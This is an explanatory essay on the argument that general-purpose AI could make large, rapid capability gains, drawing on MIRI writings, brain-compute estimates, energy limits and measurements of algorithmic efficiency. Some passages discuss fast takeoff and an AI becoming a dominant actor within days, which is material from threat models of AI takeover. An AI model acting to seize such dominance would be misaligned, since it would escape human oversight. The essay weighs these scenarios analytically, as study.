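# Why general-purpose AI systems may make large and rapid gains in capability, including when a start-up is bought and given far more computing power

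## The argument and the terms it uses

General-purpose AI means an AI system that can do many kinds of mental work, such as programming, planning and scientific reasoning, whereas a chess program can do only one. Forecasters have long disagreed about what happens after such a system reaches roughly human ability. The argument for large and rapid gains is that the human brain is far from the limit of what hardware and software can do, and that AI could cover part of the remaining distance within about a year. In the best-known illustration, a large firm buys a promising start-up and gives the start-up's system far more computing power (compute), so that a capability people expected in decades arrives almost at once. Progress might instead slow around the human level if that level is close to some natural limit.

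Laid out in steps, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computer hardware can far outperform the human brain.
2. So can software: a program can get far more out of a given amount of calculation than the brain does.
3. Once a method works, its owner can quickly add compute to it.

Therefore general-purpose AI may make gains beyond the human level that are both large and rapid.

### What each premise contributes

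The premises about hardware and software concern the size of the gain. Most of the texts that support them come from staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. Nate Soares treated the two separately in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015). He argued that physics seems to allow a computer to simulate a human brain at thousands of times its normal speed. He also expected engineers to build "better reasoners (rather than just faster reasoners)" that do more with the same computing resources. Either faster hardware or better software could produce a large gain without the other. For example, an AI that thought exactly like a person, but a thousand times faster, would not need better software.

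The argument expects gains to be rapid because it assumes that computing power can be added quickly. Brains cannot grow on demand, and MIRI's *The Problem* gives the width of the human birth canal as one bottleneck on their evolution. It says that giving an AI ten times the computing power, however, is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), which answers a sceptical talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, similarly says that "expanding to fill more hardware is just copying code." Without this premise, the eventual gain could be just as large, but it might take a century.

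A company with enough money can buy chips quickly, but it cannot count on getting new algorithms as quickly, and it cannot install chips that are physically possible but that no factory makes. The gain that could arrive within a year therefore depends on existing methods and hardware, so this premise may cover only a small fraction of the room for improvement that the other two premises describe.

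Three things also have to hold before extra compute produces a jump in general ability. First, more computation has to improve ability, and for some problems it barely helps. The reply to Cegłowski concedes that all the compute in the universe could not crack a 2048-bit encryption key by brute force, though it adds that human ingenuity does not depend on factoring large numbers. Second, the improvement has to extend to many tasks. Soares attributed to the economist Robin Hanson versions of the view that human intelligence is a collection of special-purpose modules, so computers will keep improving task by task and never become general. Soares answered that people master fields foreign to their ancestors, which would be odd if every skill needed its own module. Finally, there has to be spare compute when the method appears. This seems to be the weakest point in the argument, because a developer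 that already runs its best method on nearly every chip it can get has little left to add.

None of the premises requires an AI that improves itself. People can write the program, buy the chips and connect the two. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that self-improvement is "only one input" into the question of how ability grows with resources. His example was the board game Go. The program AlphaGo began with a large store of human games. Less than two years later, its human-designed successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with none and surpassed every human player after three days of play against itself. But Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and a board that a computer can simulate perfectly, and the three days don't include the years of research behind the method. The example shows that, in one narrow domain, a large and rapid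 gain is possible without self-improvement.

*Foom & Doom 1* gives a more speculative version of the argument. It predicts that researchers will discover a fairly simple core of intelligence far more powerful than language models. If turning a weak version of it into a superhuman one then took very little further research, the result would probably be an "extremely sharp and local takeoff even without recursive self-improvement". In this scenario, the speed would come mostly from software. The hypothesis is hard to test because it depends on a method that nobody has found.

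Readers still often conflate rapid gains with self-improvement. In a review of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the critic Clara Collier called an intelligence explosion "a key plank of the MIRI story", and *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes that claim. MIRI's own writing encourages the conflation by mentioning a self-improvement loop in the same short passage as fast transistors and extra GPUs.

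### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the amount of calculation available to an AI system or used by it. Engineers usually count it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. An imaginary laboratory with 1,000 chips, each doing 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s, could do a little under 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) if the chips never idled. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a rival with 10,000 such chips has one order of magnitude more compute, and a rival with 100,000 has two.

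Training is the calculation that produces a model, and inference is the calculation that runs it. Suppose the laboratory spends its hundred days on training, and one copy of the finished model needs 10^14 FLOP/s to work at the speed of a person. The same 1,000 chips can then run 10,000 copies at once. Anyone with the hardware to train such a model can therefore also run many copies of it. Rob Bensinger made this part of his case in MIRI's April 2023 essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means general-purpose AI at about the human level). He wrote that finding a capable model takes far more compute than running it, and he thought this very likely to stay true. Fewer copies can run at once if each one has to reason at length before it answers.

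Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method matches last year's model with a tenth of the FLOP, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Learning efficiency is a related measure of how much skill a system gains from a given amount of data and compute. If two programs use the same compute per round, one that masters a game in a thousand rounds has higher learning efficiency than one that needs a million.

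Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so better methods count as more hardware. A laboratory that gets ten times the chips and a method four times as efficient has 40 times the effective compute, or 1.6 orders of magnitude more. Researchers translate effective compute into expected performance with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, size and data.

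Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that cognitive labour from AI models is already growing more than twentyfold a year. It attributes this growth to four trends: more efficient pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), improvements made after pre-training, larger training runs and more compute for inference. At twentyfold a year, a sudden hundredfold gain in AI labour would equal about a year and a half of ordinary progress, much less than the decades in the start-up story.

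### Overhang, takeoff and discontinuity

A hardware overhang is existing compute that someone could apply at once when a method able to use it appears. Suppose the laboratory with 1,000 chips finds a powerful method while a large firm has 100,000 suitable chips busy with other work. The overhang is then a factor of 100. If the laboratory had needed all 100,000 chips to find the method, there would be no overhang in this example. Bensinger suspected that the real overhang is large. In his essay for MIRI, he wrote that the world probably already has more than enough compute for general-purpose AI, if anyone knew how to train it in a remotely efficient way. He gave no estimate, and one seems hard to make because the size of the overhang depends on the efficiency of a method that does not yet exist.

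Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. *Superintelligence FAQ* imagines a slow case in which the AIs of 2190 may count as superintelligent, but people have expected them for generations. At the fast extreme is "foom", which the critique *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* defines as a rise from one human's ability to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. An argument about gains within a year or so needs only a moderate takeoff, so objections to foom do not automatically count against it.

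The camps can also disagree less than their labels suggest. Bensinger understands the "soft takeoff" scenarios of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to also leave little time between human-level scientific ability and superintelligence. In 2023 he thought Christiano was betting on decades of progress before AI reached that ability.

A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. To measure one, forecasters need a metric that rises steadily, such as a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Suppose time horizons double every four months, and a new system appears one month after the previous best with eight times its horizon. That is three doublings, or twelve months of progress. Only one month passed, so the discontinuity is eleven months. A takeoff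 can be fast without a discontinuity if the trend was already steep.

### How the argument developed

The oldest part of the argument is about self-improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The phrase now also appears in ordinary news coverage. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* used it to describe what may be starting if the heads of the leading AI companies are right.

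In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast Good's idea as a question about returns on investment, namely how much cognitive ability a system gains when it uses the ability it already has to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down its return curves formally and state which curves it thinks the historical record has ruled out.

A year later Bostrom offered a formula that leaves room for causes other than self-improvement. His fourth chapter, as *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to it, puts the question, is about how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent. Bostrom's answer is a ratio:

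rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so a system with high recalcitrance improves little for each unit of work. The rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, so if both stay constant, intelligence rises in a straight line. Good's explosion comes from growing optimisation power. Once the system itself supplies most of the design effort, optimisation power grows with intelligence, and if recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. The premise about adding compute concerns recalcitrance. When a working method can use chips that somebody already owns, the next improvement takes little effort, so recalcitrance drops and progress speeds up even if the same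 people are doing the same amount of work. When the spare chips run out, recalcitrance rises again.

The ratio is useful for sorting claims but poor for forecasting, because intelligence has no agreed unit and analysts can usually infer recalcitrance only afterwards, from how much progress a given effort produced.

MIRI separated the speed of a takeoff from its date. MIRI's *Why AI Safety?*, an older page on the institute's reasons for its work, said smarter-than-human AI could be "15 years away, or 150 years". It added that progress would probably accelerate as AI neared human ability, which would leave researchers little time to change direction. A person can accept that progress would accelerate without having a view on the date.

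In his 2023 essay for MIRI, Bensinger discussed hardware and software together and listed human mental limits such as a small working memory. He called the case for rapid superiority disjunctive, meaning that any one of several advantages (speed, mathematical skill, the ability to scale with hardware) could be enough. That fairly describes the case for a large gain, but the case for a rapid one has fewer independent reasons behind it. Without self-improvement or a sudden algorithmic breakthrough, it depends on how much compute people can add, and how soon.

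In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, also from 2023, Bensinger made "High Early Capabilities" a separate premise. He counted general-purpose AI with human-level scientific reasoning as invented once a developer correctly recognises that it can build a working system within a year. He expected developers to scale such systems to dangerous levels within five years of that point, perhaps much sooner. He acknowledged that MIRI had never written a canonical statement of why it expects these systems to be so powerful, and he referred readers to a few separate essays and comments instead.

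## How far computer hardware can outdo the brain

The gap between brains and computer hardware depends on the measure. A chip switches about a million times faster than a neuron, but a leading AI chip draws about 90 times as much power as a whole brain. Forecasters care most about total operations per second, but estimates of how many would match the brain differ by a factor of 100 million.

### Brain and machine, one quantity at a time

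*Brain Efficiency*, a long essay by the engineer Jacob Cannell, compares the brain with computers and collects many of the relevant figures for the brain. The Rubin GPU, which NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, has in full production in 2026, is a suitable machine for the comparison. NVIDIA gives specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts a single Rubin's power use at roughly 1.8 kilowatts.

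| | Human brain | One Rubin GPU | Site with 40,000 Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest switching rate | about 1,000 a second | about a billion a second | about a billion a second |
| Signal speed | up to 100 m/s | about 150 million m/s | about 150 million m/s |
| Size | about a litre | fits in a hand | one or more large buildings |
| Power | 10 to 20 watts | 1,800 watts | 100 million watts |
| Memory | 0.1 to 125 terabytes (disputed) | 0.288 terabytes | 12,000 terabytes |
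| Operations per second | 10^13 to 10^21 (disputed) | 1.75×10^16 | 7×10^20 |

The operations in the last row are on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. With 16-bit numbers, a Rubin does 4×10^15 operations a second.

Chips switch and carry signals about a million times faster than the brain does, but the time they spend reading memory keeps them from thinking a million times faster. A chip running a large model has to read a great many stored numbers at every step. A Rubin chip reads 19.2 terabytes a second, enough to go through its whole memory about 67 times. A program that needed everything in memory at each step could therefore take only about 67 steps a second, whatever the clock rate. Engineers can raise this limit by spreading the model over more chips, so that each chip has less to read.

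It is unclear how much information the brain stores. Cannell multiplied about 2×10^14 synapses (the connections between neurons) by 5 bits each and got 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. He later estimated about 10 terabytes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argued in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that the brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes, because even that would require permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years. He raised his ceiling to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word.

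If Byrnes's revised figure is right, one Rubin could hold everything a person knows. Storing ten terabytes would take 35 Rubins, and 125 terabytes would take about 430. Byrnes also came to think that a system needs far more capacity while it is learning than it needs to store what it has learned, so 100 gigabytes may be too little for a machine that has to learn as people do.

### How much computation it takes to match the brain

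In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joe Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task that a person can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts. He was not estimating the minimum needed, and he compared the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows that so many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

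Carlsmith put most weight on a method that counts signals between cells. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thought each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals through synapses every second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He separately allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which gives the same range. He guessed that learning fits within this range too, and that the brain's slower chemical signals add little. Neuroscientists cannot yet confirm these estimates, because they cannot reliably measure how a neuron in a behaving animal turns its inputs into outputs.

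Another method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. Neural networks that predict the output of the retina use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which suggests 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. But the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes just 10^9 calculations a second. Scaling up his figure gives 10^12 to 10^15. Carlsmith also scaled up from an image-recognition network and got 10^13 to 3×10^17, though he called two of the inputs "very made-up".

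Carlsmith looked more briefly at communication, since a computer also has to move information between its parts. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a machine can follow the links of a large random network. It counts each signal through a synapse as following one link and estimates 2×10^13 to 6×10^14 TEPS for the brain. Leading supercomputers did about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. At that ratio, a computer that matched the brain's communication would do roughly 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. A looser comparison by Paul Christiano pointed to 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

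Carlsmith's remaining method uses a physical limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer described in 1961. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. It has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Once a computer has reset the cell to 0, only one state is possible and the entropy is zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, they gain it as heat:

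minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to 1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3×10^-21 joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses 20 joules a second, which is enough for at most 20 / (3×10^-21), or about 7×10^21, erasures a second.

An ordinary FLOP erases several bits. Carlsmith calculated that an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could do about 10^21 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, or 10^19 if its multiplying circuits worked as today's do. This doesn't strictly limit how much computation a computer would need to match the brain, because the brain may not work through anything like FLOP, and in theory a computer can do a long calculation with very few erasures. The physicist Jared Kaplan, in notes that Open Philanthropy published, compared such bounds to using the world's population as an upper limit on fraudulent votes in a US election.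 He still thought they were a helpful answer to people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and he gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He found the arguments for needing less than his main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s stronger than the arguments for needing more.

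Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argued for a much higher estimate of the brain's computing power. They started from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s and made two corrections. They added three orders of magnitude because a real neuron is more complex than a unit in an artificial network. One research team needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to predict the signals of a single brain cell. They added two more because a neuron that fires about once a second still has to make perhaps 100 computations a second to determine whether to fire. Their result was 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s.

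The weak point in estimates based on imitating neurons is that a computer may need far less power to achieve what neurons do. Byrnes pointed out that a laptop can multiply numbers directly or simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. In a 2025 update, he added that perfectly reproducing the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, required a PC with a clock about 1,000 times as fast as the console's, although PCs of the 1990s had run good-enough imitations. Byrnes considered 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound" for human-level AI.

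Landauer's limit is another reason to doubt that the brain performs 10^21 FLOP-like operations per second. At that limit, twenty watts would be enough for only about seven bit erasures per operation, so the brain would have to be almost perfectly efficient. The high figure more plausibly measures how much computation a digital computer needs to imitate neurons. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not treat it as a requirement for AI either. They gave an 80% chance that human-level AI would need an amount of computation within four orders of magnitude of the brain's.

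### What follows from the low and high estimates

The estimates imply very different things about cost and about how much existing hardware can do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an H100, NVIDIA's leading chip in 2023, does about 10^15 FLOP/s of useful work and could cost about $2.50 an hour to rent in bulk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, estimates that the largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. That would be about 1.5×10^21 useful FLOP/s.

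| FLOP/s needed to match one brain | H100s needed | Cost per hour | Brains that Colossus 2 could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 2.5 cents | 150 million |
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.50 | 1.5 million |
| 10^17 | 100 | $250 | 15,000 |
| 10^20 | 100,000 | $250,000 | 15 |
| 10^21 | 1,000,000 | $2.5 million | 1 or 2 |

These numbers cover only operations, and memory needs could raise the number of chips required. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, hardware already has well over the brain's computing power, and developers still lack the software. An artificial worker that needed 10^17 FLOP/s would cost more per hour than most human professionals, though a large firm could still afford thousands.

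If the highest estimate is right, the largest data centre in the world could match only one or two brains, and a developer with a working method would have little existing hardware to expand into. That would seriously weaken the argument that gains will be rapid, but the shortage would not last if present trends continued. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate that multiplies it by ten in about two years.

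### Whether the brain is close to the limits of energy efficiency

Yudkowsky estimated that the brain's computation is "something like half a million times less efficient than ...", in a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. One of his reasons was that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can send another signal.

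Cannell thinks the brain is about as good as a conventional computer of its size and power could be. He argues that kT ln 2, about 0.02 electronvolts, is too low a minimum energy for any practical device, because it applies to a switch that gives the wrong answer half the time or takes forever to change state. By his figures, a noisy but usable switch needs about 0.1 electronvolts and a highly reliable one about 1.

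Cannell then applies these minimums to the brain's wiring and synapses. He argues that a bit loses roughly one such unit of energy for every nanometre it travels along an ordinary wire. The brain is mostly wiring, and he calculates a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for its whole length. Each synapse does something like a multiplication with analog signals, which vary continuously in strength. Doing this with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 electric charges, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt across all the brain's synapses. The brain uses 10 watts by his count, only 5 to 50 times the combined minimum of 0.2 to 2 watts.

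*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, replied to each step of Cannell's argument. A reliable switch has to hold more energy than kT ln 2, but a machine can in principle recover most of it when it erases the bit. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to be analog. Cannell's analog version takes about 6,000 electronvolts, while the minimum for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Superconducting wires, which have no electrical resistance, already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. DaemonicSigil concluded that Cannell had shown at most that better computers are hard to engineer, not that thermodynamics rules them out.

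In the discussion that followed, Cannell answered that he had always meant the kind of computer people know how to build, which erases bits and loses the energy. He conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He also pointed out that hardly anyone works on reversible computers, which would avoid those losses.

The physicists Carlsmith consulted were also divided. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is close to Landauer's limit. He noted that living things sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert presumed that evolution has highly optimised the brain because it uses so much energy. He also said that physicists in his field regard logically reversible computation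 as a non-starter.

The two sides are partly talking about different limits. The brain's energy use can be hundreds of thousands of times above kT ln 2 and still be hard to beat with ordinary wires and switches. DaemonicSigil seems clearly right about the physical limit. Cannell's engineering claim is harder to judge, but the chips made since he wrote are consistent with it so far. *Brain Efficiency* predicted that GPUs would improve by less than a factor of ten before reaching their practical limits. By Cannell's figures, GPUs of the early 2020s did up to 10^15 low-precision operations a second on about 300 watts, or roughly 3×10^12 per joule. A Rubin GPU does about 10^13 8-bit operations per joule, around three times as many.

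Whether chips already do more operations per joule than the brain depends on which figure in Carlsmith's range is right. If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain does the equivalent of 5×10^13 operations per joule, five times as many as a Rubin. If it takes 10^13, the Rubin is 20 times as efficient as the brain, and if it takes 10^17, the brain is 500 times as efficient as the Rubin.

### Energy per operation and total performance

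The brain's efficiency does not limit what a large machine can do, because a machine can use far more energy. A one-gigawatt site draws as much power as 50 million brains at 20 watts each, and Colossus 2, at 1,246 megawatts, draws as much as 62 million. Even if an artificial brain needed 100 times the energy of a natural one, a gigawatt would power half a million of them.

Electricity is also a fairly small part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the capital cost of the site at $35.8 billion in August 2026, when it had 946 megawatts of computing hardware. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running that hardware at full power would cost about $830 million a year. Five years of electricity would therefore cost a little over a tenth as much as the site itself, so an owner can accept a lot of wasted energy if the work is valuable.

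One participant in the discussion with DaemonicSigil made the same point to Cannell more bluntly: "you just make more GPUs." Cannell replied that this takes time and money, and that NVIDIA was not yet making a million high-end GPUs a year. He estimated in 2023 that the world had fewer than a million suitable GPUs. Colossus 2 alone now has the computing power of almost one and a half million H100s, so the total amount of hardware was far from fixed. But that growth took about three years, and Cannell was mainly arguing against the idea that an AI could multiply its hardware within days.

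His view implies that much of the growth in computing power has to come from building more hardware. The figures for the largest sites fit this. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven. Computing power at the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year and electrical power about 2.3-fold, which leaves a factor of only about 1.4 a year for more efficient hardware. Builders can put up a large site in under two years, but not in a few weeks.

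### Cost and speed if the brain is efficient

Even on Cannell's view, artificial brains would be cheap. He estimated that one GPU of 2021 had enough processing power for a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory it needed. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the network and run about 1,000 copies of it at once, using a kilowatt or less per copy. That is up to 100 times the power a brain uses by his count, but at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each copy would cost at most ten cents an hour. He thought that if researchers understood what is still unknown about how the brain works, they could train such a system in about a month for roughly $1 million. He expected better software and brain-like chips to eventually reduce the power needed to about 10 watts.

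He also argued that the brain is slow because slowness saves energy. If engineers built an electronic copy that used 10 watts at the brain's own speed, running it 1,000 times faster would take about 10 kilowatts, and running it a million times faster about 10 megawatts. Because power would rise in proportion to speed, each thought would use the same amount of energy. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the thousandfold version would do about six weeks of non-stop thinking in an hour, using a dollar's worth of electricity. No such chip exists at the scale of a brain, and the hardware would probably cost much more than the electricity.

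Heat would eventually limit how fast a brain-sized device could run. Cannell calculated that a device running 1,000 times faster than the brain would give off about as much heat for its surface area as a GPU, which engineers can cool. At a million times the speed, it would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. The exact temperature means little, because his formula assumes that the device loses heat only by radiation, while liquid or air carries heat away from real brains and chips. But the device would still produce 10 megawatts of heat, and nobody knows how to remove that much from something so small.

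A larger machine would be easier to cool, but its signals would have further to travel. A nerve signal at 100 metres a second crosses 10 centimetres of brain in a thousandth of a second. A machine that runs 1,000 times faster has a millionth of a second for the same step, which is long enough for an electrical signal to cover about 150 metres. The machine could therefore fill a building, although longer wires would use more energy and network equipment would add delays. A machine a million times faster than the brain would have to fit within about 15 centimetres. On these assumptions, a thousandfold speed-up of a brain-like design looks feasible, but a millionfold one does not. That would allow most of what Soares had in mind when he wrote of simulating a brain at thousands of times its normal speed.

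Yudkowsky expects a further gain from running operations in sequence. A chip can perform a billion operations one after another in a second, while a brain can perform only about 100, so he thinks a skilled builder could get general intelligence from fewer total operations. Cannell objects that a chip with 100 billion transistors leaves nearly all of them idle if it runs one instruction at a time, and that the best AI systems are highly parallel. He adds that people recognise a complex scene in a tenth of a second to a second, which is only a dozen to a hundred steps for the brain. If a mind needs about that many steps, it can think faster only by taking each step faster. However, his evidence comes mostly from vision, and research or planning may leave more room for shortcuts.

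## How much better AI software could become

One recent estimate is that better software cuts the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about sixfold each year, though the same method gives results ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. Nobody knows how long such gains can continue, and guesses about the limit range from 10,000 to 10 billion times the learning efficiency of the brain.

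### Human mental limits

In a 2023 essay for MIRI, Bensinger argued that human scientific ability is unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible, because natural selection never acted on it directly. Early humans did not need astrophysics or category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) to survive. The closest skill they needed was something like telling four objects from five at a glance. But engineers can build and train an AI specifically for mathematics or engineering.

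He added that people are bad at some of the basic steps of scientific work. They can barely multiply two fairly small numbers in their heads, because working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few items. A machine could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures in its working memory and notice connections that nobody would find by studying them a few at a time. People are also prone to biases and blind spots, and Bensinger noted that scientists have often taken decades to make technically simple advances.

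These weaknesses make it hard to believe that the brain is the best possible scientist, but they don't show how much better another design would be. People already make up for some of them with paper and computers, so an AI that was better only at mental arithmetic would have little advantage over a mathematician with a laptop. A technically simple idea can also be hard to find among a million other simple ideas.

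Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, looked for signs that extra ability stops being useful near the top of the human range. He cited a long-running American study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people. About 1% of the general population hold a patent, compared with 3.8% of the bottom quarter of the study group, 7.5% of the top quarter and 19% of a separate group selected as the most able one in 10,000. These rates show no sign of levelling off as ability rises, though good schools and connections may explain part of the increase.

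Sotala also listed physical limits on the brain, such as its energy supply and its wiring, which takes up a growing share of its volume as neurons are added. It would be a coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out at exactly the level these limits allow. He conceded that returns may have been diminishing all along. A much better mind would then still be possible, but it would gain less from each improvement.

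### The limits of prediction

A better thinker may gain little if the world is too hard to predict. Sotala took this objection from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argued that uncertainty grows with each step into the future until more computing power no longer helps. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely allows about ten more doublings before the forecast becomes useless, which adds about 20 days. Adding another 20 days takes another thousandfold improvement.

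Sotala accepted that such limits exist but doubted that people are close to them. His main evidence came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Greece would remain in the European Union. The best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. At least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on forecasting, so they did not need exponentially more effort to predict three times as far ahead.

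An AI might do better still, partly because human mental simulations are small. The psychologist Gary Klein found that they usually contain about three causes and six steps, while computer models can track thousands of variables. However, Sotala warned that adding memory chips would not automatically enlarge an AI's working memory. In people, working memory seems to depend partly on telling relevant from irrelevant information, which is closer to a software problem.

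The tournament is weaker evidence about forecasting the distant future. In earlier research by Philip Tetlock, who also led the tournament, experts forecast long-term political events no better than ordinary newspaper readers did. That could mean the experts were poor forecasters or that nobody can forecast such events. Weather was once hard to forecast too, and became more predictable only after meteorologists developed better theories and instruments.

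Unpredictability matters more for some tasks than for others. It hardly affects mathematics or much of programming, where an AI can check its own answers without waiting for real-world results. It matters more in politics or war, although someone who reacts well to surprises has an advantage even without foreseeing them. Sotala concluded that the limits of prediction put no meaningful upper bound on AI's abilities in practice.

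He also could not rule out an AI becoming a dominant actor within days or weeks. This is much weaker support for rapid gains, because failing to prove a minimum time is not evidence that the time will be short.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an early measurement of algorithmic efficiency in image recognition. Matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012, when that landmark program appeared.

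General-purpose models are harder to compare. A test that is difficult for one generation is often trivial for the next, so old and new models rarely have informative scores on the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by linking 38 tests through the models that had taken several of them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and assumed that:

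score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that test. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once, which puts every model on a single scale.

To separate better methods from more compute, Ho and colleagues related capability to training compute F:

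C = k × ln F + b

The number k describes how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, and b describes the quality of the method. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Llama, Meta's series of models. Each generation includes models of several sizes that Meta trained in the same way, so differences in capability within a generation should come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168.

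Using k, they calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The result is sensitive to k, because k is in the exponent. The estimate is about fivefold a year from the oldest Llama generation, fourfold from Llama 2 and twentyfold from Llama 3.1. Statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates can change them by almost a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

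The same calculation suggests that roughly half of recent progress, or a little more, came from better methods. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year even if compute had stayed constant. However, the formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, and Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

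### How far the gains depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the assumption fails for the most important innovation they studied. They started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed one innovation at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 from multiplying the separate results. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested brought the total to only about 76.

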